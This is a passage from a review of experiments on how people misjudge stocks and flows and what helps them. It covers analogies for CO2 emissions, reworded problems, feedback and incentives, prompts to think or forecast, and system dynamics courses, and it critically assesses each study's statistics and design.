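Among 100 university students, the analogy helped only those who read the rates as text. Among these text readers, the average estimate was 3.9 gigatonnes with the analogy and 5.3 without it. Among students who saw the graph, the average was higher with the analogy than without it (6.1 against 5.2), though the difference could be due to chance. In a second study, with 335 members of the Australian public, the analogy lowered the average from 5.8 to 5.1, just at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants again gave higher estimates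 with the graph than with the text.

These gains are modest. With emissions of 5.1 gigatonnes a year, CO2 would still accumulate. Of the people who had the analogy and the text, only 17% of the students and 11% of the public gave the exact answer, and nobody given the graph did. A lower average doesn't prove better understanding either, since people who merely felt emissions should fall further would also bring it down. The treatment also combined a vivid story with a matching exercise, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

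Guy and colleagues also asked about climate policy, because people who understand accumulation might see less reason to wait. Among the students, 81% of those who had read the analogy wanted to act now even at significant cost, compared with 52% of the others. But students who favoured acting now were no more accurate about emissions than those who preferred to wait, so better understanding probably didn't persuade them. In the public sample, the analogy had no overall effect on policy preferences.

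### Why a new setting can fail where an analogy succeeds

The matching exercise may explain the difference between the bathtub cover story and the bathtub analogy. A student who sees a line graph about bathwater may read it like any other graph and look for the peaks, but someone who has to say what the tap and the drain stand for is thinking about how the two flows affect the level. If the matching is what helps, a familiar setting alone should do little to improve reasoning.

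Newell and colleagues found otherwise with students at the University of New South Wales. They showed one group a personal debt that rises from about $600 and levels off at $950 in week 21. The debtor earns $40 a week and by week 11 is spending $90. Students used on-screen sliders to set spending for the remaining weeks, and it had to fall to $40 for the debt to stop growing. A second group did the same task with CO2, where concentration replaced debt, emissions replaced spending and natural absorption replaced earnings. A third group did the CO2 version with instructions to think of emissions as spending, concentration as debt and absorption as earnings.

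| Version | Students | Flows correctly made equal at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 25 | 52% |
| CO2 | 25 | 8% |
| CO2 with the debt analogy | 25 | 28% |

The plain change of setting did best, with no matching at all. The gain from the analogy is less certain, because it amounts to seven students against two (p = .14 by Fisher's exact test). Newell and colleagues measured how far each student's line was from the correct one. Starting from even odds, their analysis gives a 24% probability that the analogy made no difference. They also ran the three groups one after another over four months rather than assigning students at random, a weakness that seems unlikely to have produced a gap as large as 52% against 8%.

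An earlier experiment by Moxnes and Saysel, which Guy and colleagues summarise, also fits the explanation badly. Participants estimated the emissions, decade by decade, that would stabilise CO2 at a given concentration. One version replaced the atmosphere with a children's air mattress and never mentioned CO2. Another asked people to picture the atmosphere as a balloon with one opening that lets air in and one that lets it out. People overestimated in every version, but the air mattress reduced the error most. The balloon, which was the explicit analogy, produced the largest overestimates.

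So matching is neither necessary nor sufficient. A familiar setting may help when people already have a rule for acting in it and that rule happens to fit the question. People know to spend less when a debt is growing, and this fits Newell and colleagues' task, where the correct line slopes downwards. They have no comparable rule for a line graph of bathwater. A balloon is familiar too, but few people have tried to keep one at a constant size while air leaks out of it.

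This account makes the debt result less encouraging, because a student could draw a falling line without working out how spending and earnings determine the debt. A problem about savings can test this account. Someone who wants a healthy balance has no reason to think of cutting the inflow, so the everyday rule no longer leads to the answer. The same researchers later reframed the problem as one of managing savings and concluded that the improvement with debt had been a coincidence and did not reflect a better grasp of stocks and flows.

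Putting the problem in a new setting also has a practical limit. Someone who has to judge a climate policy can't answer a question about credit cards instead, and must apply that answer to CO2. Most of Newell and colleagues' third group failed at this step, and Gonzalez and Wong's participants got little help with it from practice problems that looked different. An analogy at least addresses this step, though it has so far helped only a minority.

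### Adding one sentence

Much smaller changes in wording can also have large effects. Fischer (2015) argues in *Understanding Dynamic Systems and Non-linearity* that the standard problems lead people to calculate when they only need to see which flow is larger. Even the written version of the department store task, which has no graph, looks like an arithmetic exercise.

In an experiment with 170 people, Fischer and Degen changed details of the problem but kept its structure. In the written version, the share of correct solutions rose from 40% to 80% when people were told how many customers were in the store at the start. The answers don't depend on that number, so it shouldn't help anyone who reasons from the flows.

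Fischer and Degen also tested a graph task in which people saw the path of the stock and drew the flows that would produce it. The original format showed the inflow as a line and the outflow as a single dot, which had puzzled people in a pilot study. When Fischer and Degen showed both flows as lines and gave the starting number, correct solutions rose from 16% to as much as 40%. It made no difference whether the inflow shown had the same shape as the stock, although they had expected people to do worse when it did, because they might copy that shape.

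Fischer thinks the starting number helped because people were trying to keep a running total and needed somewhere to begin. The number may also have reassured people who would otherwise have answered "can't be determined". But at most about a quarter of Cronin and colleagues' students gave that answer when asked about the fullest minute in the short task, too few to explain a 40-point gain.

The drawing experiment at MIT supports Fischer's interpretation. Those students could see the starting level but had no figures to work with, and only 54% drew a correct path. A starting number therefore seems to help people who have figures to add to it. It is useful to include in a written problem, but the improvement it brings is weak evidence that people understood accumulation all along. Fischer still argues, partly from her later work with Degen and Funke on verbal formats, that earlier researchers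 underestimated how well people reason about stocks. The jump from 40% to 80% supports her in part, because it shows that a low score on the standard written task does not mean a person is unable to work out the answer.

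## Do incentives, feedback and prompts to think help?

Some people who fail stock-flow problems can evidently solve them when the wording changes slightly. Perhaps they aren't trying hard enough, since a quick look at the graph suggests an answer and participants in most experiments lose nothing by being wrong. Researchers have tried to get people to think harder by rewarding correct answers, telling them when they are wrong, and giving them a small task first.

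If carelessness is the problem, incentives, feedback and prompts to think should each help quickly. They should help much less if people don't know that a stock rises whenever inflow exceeds outflow, because more effort may only make them apply the correlation heuristic more carefully.

### A reward for getting it right

Cronin and colleagues used the chance to leave early as a reward. They gave a graph covering 30 minutes at a department store to 69 management undergraduates at George Mason University, who were taking part for course credit. Thirty-seven answered the four questions once. The other 32 took their answers to the experimenter, who marked each one right or wrong and sent them back to the same graph if any were wrong. This group could leave when all four answers were right, or after an hour. Most people finish the task in under ten minutes, so a student who got everything right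 the first time could leave most of an hour early.

On their first attempt, 16% of these students correctly said when the store was fullest and 13% when it was emptiest. Among students offered no reward, the figures were 19% and 22%. Most students offered the reward still answered wrongly, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. By a standard approximation, the reward's true effect on the first question could be anywhere from a loss of 21 percentage points to a gain of 15.

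The reward also gave people little reason to think hard about their first answer, because if it was wrong they only had to go to the experimenter and try again. A cash prize only for a correct first answer would be a better test. Still, Cronin and Gonzalez had also found that extra motivation did not improve people's answers.

### Being told that an answer is wrong

The same 32 students learned when they had made a mistake, but not what it was. The table shows the share who had found each answer by each attempt. For comparison, the last column shows how someone would do by guessing, as explained below.

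| Attempt | Fullest minute found | Emptiest minute found | Guessing among nine options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 13% | 11% |
| 2 | 28% | 25% | 22% |
| 3 | 56% | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 66% | 63% | 44% |
| 5 | 69% | 72% | 56% |
| 6 | 72% | 81% | 67% |
| 7 | 81% | 84% | 78% |

Students reached 81% and 84% by the sixth attempt according to the paper's text, but by the seventh according to its table. Nobody improved after that. Six students never found the fullest minute and five never found the emptiest.

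Cronin and colleagues argue that people who had merely been careless would have corrected themselves as soon as they heard that they were wrong. But only 4 of the 27 students who had missed the fullest minute (15%) found it on the second attempt, about the same as the success rate on the first. More succeeded on the third attempt (9 of the remaining 23), but the researchers ran a statistical test only on the difference between the first two.

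The rise to more than 80% could have come from students eliminating wrong answers. The graph has only a few conspicuous points: the first and last minutes, the highest and lowest points for arrivals, the peak for departures, the two minutes when the gap between the lines is widest in each direction, and the minute when the lines cross. Together with "can't be determined", these nine options account for about 96% of the wrong answers to each question. A student who tried them in random order, without repeating any, would get the results in the last column of the table.

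The real students did better than this on the third and fourth attempts, but they had no reason to guess at random. The minute with the fewest arrivals, for example, is an unlikely choice for when the store was fullest. Someone who ruled out three of the nine options at the start would have a 50% chance of finding the answer by the third attempt, which is close to how the students did.

So elimination could explain most of the rise, although the experiment doesn't show that it did. An hour is also long enough to add up 30 minutes of arrivals and departures. And a student who had ticked "can't be determined" learned from being marked wrong that the question had an answer. Cronin and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations by giving each successful student a new graph. The success rate among those who had only worked through the options would presumably have fallen back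 to around 16%.

In *Metacognition in action as a possible explanation for stock-flow failure*, Aşık and Doğança Küçük (2021) recorded 40 students from a mathematics education degree at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul thinking aloud during up to two attempts at each of two problems, the department store task and then a bathtub problem. After the first attempt at each, a facilitator said only "correct" or "incorrect".

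Six of the 40 students answered all four store questions correctly on the first try, and 8 of the other 34 did so on the second. On the easier bathtub problem, 20 were right on the first try and 7 of the other 20 on the second.

With only one retry, students had little chance to find the answer by eliminating wrong ones, and the recordings suggest that those who corrected their answers had changed their approach. They wondered aloud whether to compare the areas on the graph or calculate the difference for each minute. One suspected that focusing on the peaks and troughs had been the mistake.

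Many of the others kept their original plan and looked for slips in their arithmetic or drawing, and some insisted that they had been right. That is a sensible response to being told "incorrect" if the plan seems sound, but someone who has correctly found the widest gap between two lines will find no slip to fix. Feedback that shows what the stock actually did, as a simulator does, at least gives such a person something to explain.

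Aşık and Doğança Küçük had no group that tried again without feedback, so some of the eight might have corrected their answers anyway. But in both their study and the George Mason experiment, most people who were told only that they were wrong did not find the right answer on the next try.

### Counting the people first

A prompt can also direct people towards the right calculation. Cronin and colleagues gave another 37 George Mason undergraduates a very simple graph of a store that started empty. In each of five minutes, ten people entered and five left. The students had to write down how many people were in the store each minute. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Immediately afterwards, they answered the usual four questions about a different five-minute graph.

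After the count, 27% of the students correctly said when the store was fullest and 38% when it was emptiest. An earlier group of 37 students at the same university had scored 8% and 16% on an equivalent graph without counting first. These gains are large for such a small exercise, but the evidence is uncertain (p = .06 for each question). The two groups took part in different semesters, and the two results don't independently confirm each other because the same students answered both questions.

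Eighteen of the 37 students got the count itself wrong. Most of these wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, which is the net flow each minute. They left out what was there before, which is the mistake Cronin and Gonzalez suspected. The main problem followed straight away, so these students had no chance to learn from their mistake.

| Result on the count | Students | Fullest minute correct | Emptiest minute correct |
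|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 19 | 53% | 68% |
| Wrong | 18 | 0% | 6% |

Students who can count correctly are probably better at these problems anyway, so this table alone doesn't show that counting helped them. The earlier group gives a rough idea of how many would have succeeded without counting. Three of those 37 students found the fullest minute, compared with ten after the counting exercise, all of whom had counted correctly. If the two groups were comparable, the exercise reminded some students of a sum they could already do but didn't detectably help those who couldn't do it.

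Cronin and colleagues conclude that many people lack the necessary knowledge rather than fail to use it. This is convincing for the half who failed the count. The other half could evidently add up a net flow over time, at least when the instructions told them what to write down. Yet nine of those 19 students still missed the minute when the stock was highest, on a graph with only five minutes of data.

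### Comparing a guess with a count

Correcting the count might help those who get it wrong. Phuah (2010), in *Can people learn behaviours of stock and flow using their ability to calculate running total?*, went further and confronted people with the difference between their own count and their earlier guess. This contradiction was meant to shake their confidence and lead them to discover how stocks behave.

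The participants were 53 social science undergraduates at the University of Bergen. They first drew the number of people in a supermarket for three patterns of flow, without any figures. One group then went straight to a final test, which used mirror images of the three patterns.

Another group received short, numbered versions of the three graphs and plotted the number of people minute by minute. A helper checked each plot and corrected any errors. The students then got their original drawings back and were told that any drawing that differed from the plot must be wrong. They had to write down why the number of people should rise or fall, and why at that rate.

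A third group worked through guided exercises. For each graph, they said which flow was larger, whether the stock would rise or fall, and whether it would change at an increasing, decreasing or constant rate. Then they drew the stock. A helper told them whether the drawing was right and drew the correct line if it wasn't.

| Group | Students analysed | Average score before | Average score after | Correct afterwards when the answer was a curve |
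|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 16 | 17% | 25% | 19% |
| Own running total | 16 | 21% | 46% | 25% |
| Guided exercises | 14 | 19% | 69% | 43% |

The guided exercises had the best results, with scores improving for 71% of students, compared with 31% of those who had no teaching (p = .03). In the running-total group, 44% improved, a difference from no teaching that could easily be chance (p = .47). The running total may still help, since the group's average score rose by 25 points, three times the rise without teaching, but 16 students are too few to measure such a gain well. The small sample also makes the advantage of the guided exercises over the running total uncertain. Phuah also had to exclude five students from the running-total group because helpers hadn't followed the procedure.

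During the session, some students skipped the questions that asked them to explain the contradiction. Others wrote explanations that seemed to show they had understood it, but did no better on the final test. People who see that a guess is wrong, and can even say why, may still not recognise the next problem as the same kind.

The guided exercises avoided this difficulty by giving students a procedure to repeat, so they were more like a short lesson than a prompt. They show that about half an hour of structured practice can help with very similar problems. (Students took at most 50 minutes to finish everything, including both tests.) Phuah did not test a different kind of problem or retest anyone later. Even on the mirror-image graphs, most of the guided group failed to draw the curve.

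### Getting people into an analytical frame of mind

The running count gives people part of the method, so a cleaner test of effort would encourage careful thinking without mentioning stocks. In *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?*, Baghaei Lakeh and Ghaffarzadegan (2015) tested two ways of encouraging slow, analytical thinking, which psychologists often call System 2, in an experiment with 400 people. Answering an analytical question just before the department store task made people significantly more likely to answer the stock questions correctly.

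A follow-up, *The Dual-Process Theory and Understanding of Stocks and Flows*, repeated the result and found that analytical questions roughly doubled the likelihood of a correct answer. The practical benefit depends on how many people would have been right anyway. If that figure is 16%, as on the first attempt at George Mason, doubling it still leaves about two-thirds of people wrong. The follow-up says simple interventions of this kind produce modest improvements.

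It also tested three other prompts. One group had to justify their answers, another was warned that the task was difficult, and a third read about cognitive biases and the value of analytical thinking. Of these, the follow-up reports a statistically significant improvement only for the warning. A warning doesn't explain how to solve the problem, but it may make people distrust their first answer, whereas people asked for a justification can defend that answer. For example, someone who believes the store is fullest when the gap is widest probably feels that "the gap is widest here" is a good reason.

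An analytical question or a warning can't teach people the rule about inflows and outflows, so these results imply that some of those who fail the task could have worked it out themselves. This fits the finding that the running count seemed to help only students who could already do the sum. A prompt to think can probably help people who are able to work out the rule but haven't, though their share will vary between populations.

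Having to agree with others can also make people reconsider a first answer. In the most successful treatment in *Rethinking intuition of accumulation principles*, groups received scenarios of the future and had to agree on a graph. Each person then took a test alone, and 75.9% showed a sound understanding of accumulation. That percentage matches 22 out of 29 people, so the sample may have been small. Because the treatment combined scenarios with discussion, either could have made the difference.

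### Looking at the whole pattern

More thought may not help people who focus on the wrong part of the graph, such as the minute when the gap between the flows is widest. *Do People Possess a Global and Ordinal Understanding of Accumulation?* describes a proper understanding of accumulation as global, because it covers the whole pattern, and ordinal, because it requires knowing which flow is larger but not by how much.

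Fischer and Gonzalez (2016), in *Making Sense of Dynamic Systems*, tried to encourage a global view. According to the summary by Aşık and Doğança Küçük, they first gave people activities that directed attention to a whole system rather than its details. They also rewrote the department store questions to be about the system's overall behaviour. People who received both the activities and the rewritten questions made fewer stock-flow errors.

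Either the activities or the new questions could have produced the combined result. The activities are a prompt that people might also use on an ordinary problem, whereas the new questions change the problem itself. A question about the whole period may also make the conspicuous peaks less tempting, because people no longer have to pick out one minute. To show that a change of attention is enough, a study would have to find that the activities help people answer the standard questions.

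### Forecasting a nearer date

*Understanding patterns of accumulation* (Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu, 2024) reports the largest experiment on a single prompt. Participants chose between two totals that had grown in different ways. Some read about two countries of 10 million people that had each vaccinated 2 million over 20 weeks, and chose which would be first to reach herd immunity, at 75% of the population. Others read about two music videos with 10,000 views each and chose the one more likely to go viral with extra advertising.

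Two line graphs showed how each total had grown. Both curves ended at the same height, so the right choice was the one rising faster at the end.

| Shape of the curve | People vaccinated per week by week 20 | Week when it would reach 7.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Steep at first, then flattening | 50,000 | 281 |
| Straight line | 100,000 | 75 |
| Flat at first, then steepening | 300,000 | 31 |

These figures come from extending the formulas for the three curves. Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu call the third curve exponential, but its formula is a cubic (250 times the cube of the week number). A quantity that grows exponentially rises by the same percentage every week, and people tend to badly underestimate that growth. A cubic's percentage growth keeps falling, so the experiment can't show whether the prompt would help with exponential growth.

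In a first experiment, 62% of 640 people chose correctly without a prompt. Of those who mentioned the rate of increase when explaining their choice, 95% were right, while 98% of those who talked about the first or middle part of the graph were wrong, probably because a curve that flattens has been ahead for most of the period. People who said they liked effortful thinking did slightly better, but this preference explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy.

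The second experiment had 545 participants, and everyone saw the flattening curve paired with one of the other two. Before choosing, one group forecast each graph's total for week 25, five weeks beyond the end of the curve. A second group read each graph's total for week 19, which was already on the graph. A third group had no prompt. Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu report the group sizes, the test statistics and some of the success rates, which together imply the following results.

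| Story | No prompt | Read the total for week 19 | Forecast the total for week 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 49% | 56% | 76% |
| Videos | 58% | 60% | 72% |

People who read the vaccination story without a prompt did no better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Forecasting raised success in that story by 27 percentage points (p < .001). In the video story, the gain was about half as large and not quite statistically significant (p = .052). Reading a value off the graph made no significant difference in either story. Because both prompts took about the same time, these results suggest that the benefit of forecasting came from more than a longer look at the curves. However, the advantage of forecasting over reading a value was statistically significant only in the vaccination story.

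Among people who had to choose between the straight line and the flattening curve in the vaccination story, 84.4% of those who made forecasts first chose correctly, compared with 52.4% of those who had no prompt. This was the largest difference in four such comparisons, each with about 40 to 50 people per group, so the overall figures are a better guide to the prompt's effect.

Forecasting seems to have moved people's attention to the end of the curve. In their explanations, 63% of forecasters mentioned the rate of increase, compared with 46% of people without a prompt. Forecasters also relied less on their existing beliefs, which 7% cited, compared with 19% of people without a prompt. In the first experiment, these beliefs included the idea that a government should start vaccinating early. Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu suggest that distrust of official pandemic figures in Turkey may have led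 people without a prompt to ignore the graphs. If so, the prompt may have had more errors to correct in the vaccination story than it would elsewhere.

The forecasts were often poor. Among people who saw the steepening curve in the vaccination story, only 19 of 42 put its total for week 25 in the correct quarter of the scale. But to choose correctly, people only had to rank the countries in the right order. Someone who expected 2.8 million vaccinations, when the curve pointed to 3.9 million, would still put that country ahead of one on course for 2.2 million. A manager or someone overseeing an AI system might therefore benefit from making a rough forecast before a decision, even if they aren't good at forecasting.

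It also means the prompt nearly gave people the answer, because extending both curves to week 25 and comparing them is most of what the choice requires. Each person made one choice, about the same two graphs, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would make a forecast unprompted the next time. And 218 of the 823 people recruited did not finish, which could have favoured the forecasting group if the extra step drove away the least interested people.

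The problem was also much easier than the department store task in one respect, because the graphs already showed the stock. Nothing flowed out, since people don't become unvaccinated and a video doesn't lose views, so participants only had to continue a line they could see.

Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu think a similar prompt could help with stocks and flows, perhaps by taking people through the changes in inflow and outflow before asking about the stock. That is worth testing, but forecasting how many people will be in the store a few minutes later requires the same sum as the running count. Half of the George Mason students got that sum wrong, and a student who expects the store to hold five people every minute would make the same mistake in the forecast.

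## Does a course teach people to reason about accumulation?

Unlike a prompt that reminds people of a method they already know, a course can teach the method from the beginning. Most of the courses researchers have tested are introductions to system dynamics, which include a few lessons on stocks and flows alongside others on feedback and computer simulation.

### What the lessons cover

Students first learn to tell stocks from flows in a description of an ordinary situation. For example, the patients in a hospital are a stock, and admissions and discharges are its flows. Students then draw the situation as a diagram, with a box for the stock and a pipe for each flow. Finally, they learn graphical integration, which means sketching a stock's level over time from a graph of its flows.

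The department store task doesn't test the first of these skills, because its graph already labels the flows. Kainz and Ossimitz (2002), in *Can Students Learn Stock-Flow-Thinking?*, found that many people struggle with that skill. They gave 64 Austrian business students a short story about rain running into a barrel and spilling over the edge once the barrel was full, then asked them to draw the inflow. Only 3% drew it correctly, and all the others drew the amount of water in the barrel.

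Graphical integration is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that ten people leave a store every minute, while the number entering falls in a straight line from 30 a minute to 10 over 20 minutes. The net flow falls from 20 a minute to zero, so the store keeps filling until the last moment, but more and more slowly. The net flow averages 15 a minute over the first ten minutes, which adds 150 people, and 5 a minute over the next ten, which adds 50. On a graph, the number of people inside rises steeply at first and then levels off. A student who has learned these steps draws that curve instead of the straight line that the correlation heuristic would suggest.

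### The course at MIT

Sterman (2010), in *Does Formal System Dynamics Training Improve People's Understanding of Accumulation?*, reports large improvements after an introductory course at MIT's Sloan School of Management. The figures below come from the paper's 2009 conference version.

The course was a half-semester elective in autumn 2008, with eleven 80-minute sessions, two a week. Sterman introduced stocks and flows in the first session and devoted the fourth and fifth to them. Students read textbook chapters on the subject and completed one assignment, in which they identified and mapped stocks and flows, worked through a graphical integration problem and built small simulation models. Examples in later sessions often used stock-and-flow diagrams.

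On the first day, before any teaching, 255 students did the 30-minute department store task. Of these, 51% correctly identified the minute when the most people were in the store, and 38% the minute when the fewest were. In the ninth session, 167 of the students took an unannounced second test, the drawing task with its eight flow patterns.

Sterman changed the task because students who saw the same graph twice might do better by remembering it. But he couldn't measure improvement by comparing scores on two different tasks, so he took his baseline from Cronin and colleagues' 282 students. They had done the drawing task a year earlier, on the first day of the same course, with the same instructor and in the same room.

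| Measure | First day, 2007 | Ninth session, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drawings, constant gap between the flows | 21% | 15% |
| Wrong drawings, inflow changing in a straight line | 46% | 15% |
| Wrong drawings, curved inflow | 64% | 41% |
| Wrong drawings, all patterns | 46% | 25% |
| Students who copied the shape of a flow | 32.6% | 12.7% |

Errors fell by 21 percentage points overall, and by a standard approximation the true difference is between 13 and 30. The students who had taken the lessons outperformed the earlier class most when the inflow changed in a straight line. When a rising inflow stayed above a constant outflow, 56% of the 2007 students drew the wrong path, compared with 1 of 21 students in 2008. The S-shaped inflow remained difficult. Of the 20 students who saw it after the lessons, 12 drew the stock wrongly, and 9 of those 12 copied a flow.

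Sterman did not randomly assign students to take the course, so the two classes might have differed for other reasons. They were similar in age, sex, work experience and previous degrees. However, about 16 of the 2008 students had attended a half-day climate workshop that included graphical integration exercises. Even if all of them drew the right path, excluding them would raise the error rate only from 25% to about 27%. The 2008 students had also tried a store problem on the first day, which the 2007 students had not. This probably helped little, because Phuah's untaught students improved by only 8 points between two tests taken one after the other, and the MIT students' tests were eight sessions apart.

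About a third of the first-day group did not take the second test. Losing weaker students would have raised the scores, but the students who left do not seem to have been weaker. Those who stayed had scored 50% and 38% on the two stock questions on the first day, almost exactly the same as the whole group. Sterman attributes most of the departures to the waiting list, as more people wanted to take the course than it had room for.

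The classroom setting is a bigger problem. Sterman gave the test a week after the assignment was due, so that students would be less likely to assume it was about stocks and flows. But the test showed a graph of people entering and leaving a store, and the course regularly used stock-and-flow diagrams, so students hardly had to notice that the method was relevant before applying it. Someone reading a budget or a hospital report has to notice this without the hint that a course provides.

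Sterman also found that first-day scores on the stock questions barely predicted who would succeed on the drawing task. He takes this as a sign that the course helped students who started out badly. It might also mean that the two tasks measure rather different things. Giving both tasks to students who had not taken the course would show how closely the scores normally correlate.

### A course with a randomly chosen comparison group

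Choudhary, Rao and Dutt (2023) dealt with the assignment problem more directly in *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?*. Ninety students applied for an oversubscribed course on computational modelling of social systems at the Indian Institute of Technology Mandi. A computer picked 45 of them at random to take it, and the other 45 became the comparison group.

The course had 42 hours of teaching over five months, with lectures, problems, projects and practice in building system dynamics models on a computer. Both groups did the 30-minute department store task at the start. Of the students about to take the course, 18% correctly identified the minute when the store was fullest and 18% the minute when it was emptiest, compared with 20% and 16% in the other group. Everyone later made eight drawings like those in the MIT study, four in April and four in June,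 when the course ended.

| Drawing | Month | Correct, taught | Correct, untaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April | 69% | 58% |
| 2 | April | 64% | 44% |
| 3 | April | 38% | 11% |
| 4 | April | 22% | 9% |
| 5 | June | 98% | 38% |
| 6 | June | 82% | 27% |
| 7 | June | 76% | 16% |
| 8 | June | 62% | 13% |

Overall, 64% of the taught group's drawings were correct, compared with 27% of the untaught group's. Among the wrong drawings, 59% of the taught group's copied a flow, compared with 86% of the untaught group's.

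The taught group's average lead over the untaught group grew from 18 percentage points in April to 56 in June. The June drawings were no easier, since the untaught group did slightly worse on them. This suggests that the second half of the course helped a good deal, which would support Sterman's view that his own students needed more practice. The evidence is not conclusive, because the drawings differed between the two months and the later lessons may have covered the June patterns more closely.

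Choudhary and colleagues found no significant difference on drawings 1 and 4, and suggest that these were too easy to separate the groups. Drawing 4 can't have been too easy, because only ten taught students and four untaught students got it right. With groups of 45, a real difference of that size could easily go undetected. They also report a significant difference on drawing 2, but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of .057, just above the usual threshold of .05.

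Some of the overall gap may reflect effort, since the untaught students had little reason to try hard on two half-hour tests about a course they had been turned away from. The taught students were also a year older on average, a surprisingly large difference for a random draw. But the two groups started with nearly identical scores, and neither effort nor age seems likely to account for a 56-point lead in June. The study is good evidence that a long course can teach students to sketch a stock from its flows. It doesn't show whether they can use the skill on other problems, because every test concerned people entering and leaving the same kind of place.

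### Shorter lessons and different problems

Kainz and Ossimitz tested a much smaller amount of teaching, a single 90-minute lesson on stocks and flows. The lesson covered their basic properties, common mistakes and everyday examples. The students, who were taking a compulsory statistics course at the University of Klagenfurt, took one test four weeks before the lesson and another four weeks after it.

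| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the inflow described in a story | 3% | 31% |
| Draw the outflow described in a story | 11% | 34% |
| Find the fullest moment from a table | 56% | 80% |
| Find the fullest moment from a graph | 14% | 67% |

These are big improvements for an hour and a half of teaching. The second test swapped the stories used for the table and the graph, so one test might have been easier than the other, but the design partly guards against this. The first test had a table about a hospital and a graph about a car park, and the second had a graph about the hospital and a table about the car park. If the hospital figures were easier, the gain would be overstated on the graph and understated on the table, but scores rose on both.

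Sterman objects that 94 students took the first test and only 64 took the second, so the weaker students may have dropped out. But Kainz and Ossimitz compared the same 64 people before and after, so the departures can't have raised their scores, though those who stayed may have been more willing to learn than those who left. The lack of a comparison group is the more serious weakness, because the students spent two months in a statistics course between the tests, which may have made them better at reading graphs and tables.

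Sterman doubts that short workshops can overcome the correlation heuristic. Phuah's half-hour of guided exercises is a useful comparison because three of the patterns in the final test matched patterns from MIT.

| Flows shown | Bergen, after guided exercises | MIT, before the course | MIT, after the lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both constant | 86% | 83% | 95% |
| Both falling, constant gap | 79% | 78% | 75% |
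| Inflow rising towards a constant outflow | 43% | 58% | 77% |

On the two patterns where the answer is a straight line, the exercises brought the Bergen students up to the MIT students' starting level. They were still behind on the pattern where the answer is a curve, though there were only 14 of them. Short teaching may be enough to show people which way a stock moves, but learning how its rate of change shapes the path seems to take longer.

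A longer course doesn't guarantee better results either. For *Effect of system dynamics education on systems thinking inventory task performance*, Pala and Vennix (2005) tested students before and after a 13-week introduction to system dynamics. They used three tasks, each in a separate experiment, and each produced a different result. Phuah reports these results.

| Task | Students | Before | After |
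|---|---|---|---|
| Department store, fullest minute | 163 | 38% | 60% |
| Department store, emptiest minute | 163 | 27% | 45% |
| Manufacturing, average score | 107 | 81% | 73% |
| Zero emissions, path of CO2 | 70 | 71% | 76% |
| Zero emissions, path of temperature | 70 | 31% | 24% |

In the manufacturing problem, a firm's production takes time to catch up with a rise in orders. The zero-emissions problem is about what would happen to atmospheric CO2 and global temperature if human emissions suddenly stopped.

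The students saw the department store task twice, so practice may explain part of their improvement. Students in a research methods course, who had no lessons on stocks and flows, improved less. This suggests that the teaching helped, but students were not randomly assigned to the two courses, and the groups differed in age and other ways.

The fall in scores on the manufacturing task is harder to explain. According to Sterman, it was statistically significant, and repeating a task should have helped if it had any effect. Perhaps students took less care the second time. There was also no comparison group to show whether scores would have fallen without the course. The climate task showed no significant improvement.

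The pattern may arise because both of the harder problems involve more than a single stock with its two flows. Production responds to orders after a delay, and temperature depends on heat that builds up while CO2 is high. Someone who has learned to compare arrivals with departures still has to work out which quantities are stocks and how one affects the next. But the contrast in results may be unreliable, because the three experiments involved different numbers of students and only the first had a comparison group.

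A small study by Jensen (2008), which Sterman summarises, raises a similar doubt about whether training helps people manage a stock. Participants in a simulation game had to keep populations of rabbits and foxes steady. Fifteen system dynamics students succeeded about as often as 22 engineering students and 10 first-year students. The groups were too small and too different to show that training has no effect, but there was no sign that it helped.

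### Why calculus doesn't remove the error

People who have studied calculus have learned the mathematics of accumulation. Yet before the course began, fewer than one in five students in the Indian study could say when the store was emptiest, though all of them had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Nearly 60% of the 2008 MIT students had their highest degree in one of these fields, but those students did not do significantly better than their classmates before or after the lessons.

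Calculus exercises usually come with a formula and an instruction to integrate it. The department store graph comes with neither, so students have to recognise for themselves that the number of people in the store is an accumulated total. Sterman cites extensive research showing that people often fail to carry a principle from one setting to another, even when the underlying problem is identical. He also compares the error with mistakes in judging probabilities, which often persist after formal training in statistics.

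School mathematics may even encourage the mistake. Sterman argues that early lessons emphasise reasoning about correlations, in which one quantity goes up or down with another. This works for the price and weight of a bag of apples, but a stock can rise while its inflow falls. He also suggests an evolutionary explanation. People who needed firewood could look at the woodpile and gather more when it was low, so they did not need to work out its size from how much wood had been added and burned. None of these studies tests the evolutionary explanation.

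Mathematical knowledge may still matter. Choudhary and colleagues cite two studies by Qi and Gonzalez (2015, 2019) in which Chinese students with better mathematical knowledge understood stock-flow problems better. The MIT results don't necessarily contradict this. Almost all the MIT students had strong quantitative training, including those with degrees in economics or business, and Sterman acknowledges that their training may have varied too little for an effect to be detected. A correlation between mathematics and stock-flow scores doesn't mean that another calculus course would improve stock-flow scores, because students who do well at both may simply be better at reasoning in general.

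When Phuah asked the Bergen social science students whether their education had prepared them for this kind of task, 82% said it had not.

### How long the skill lasts

In the MIT study, students took the second test about two weeks after the main lessons on stocks and flows, and had worked on an assignment on the topic in between. The final test in India came at the end of the course. Neither study tested students again later, so we don't know whether they remembered the lessons long enough to use them.

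The longest delay between teaching and testing was four weeks, after the 90-minute lesson in Austria. By then, two-thirds of the students could tell from a graph when the stock was largest, compared with one in seven before the lesson. Kainz and Ossimitz did not test the students immediately after the lesson, so we can't tell how much they had forgotten.

O'Neill and colleagues found that most of the studies in their review measured learning within minutes or hours, so whether it lasts or transfers to new problems is largely untested. They recommend testing learners again after weeks or months, using problems with the same structure but a different setting.

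Sterman wants to follow students for years to see whether they recognise stocks and flows in everyday life. He warns that researchers would have to avoid reminding participants of the subject. A former student who gets a graph of shoppers from a system dynamics teacher will probably guess which method to use. A question about staffing or household debt, included in a survey on another topic, would better test whether the student still thinks to use the method.

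## Does practice with a simulator help?

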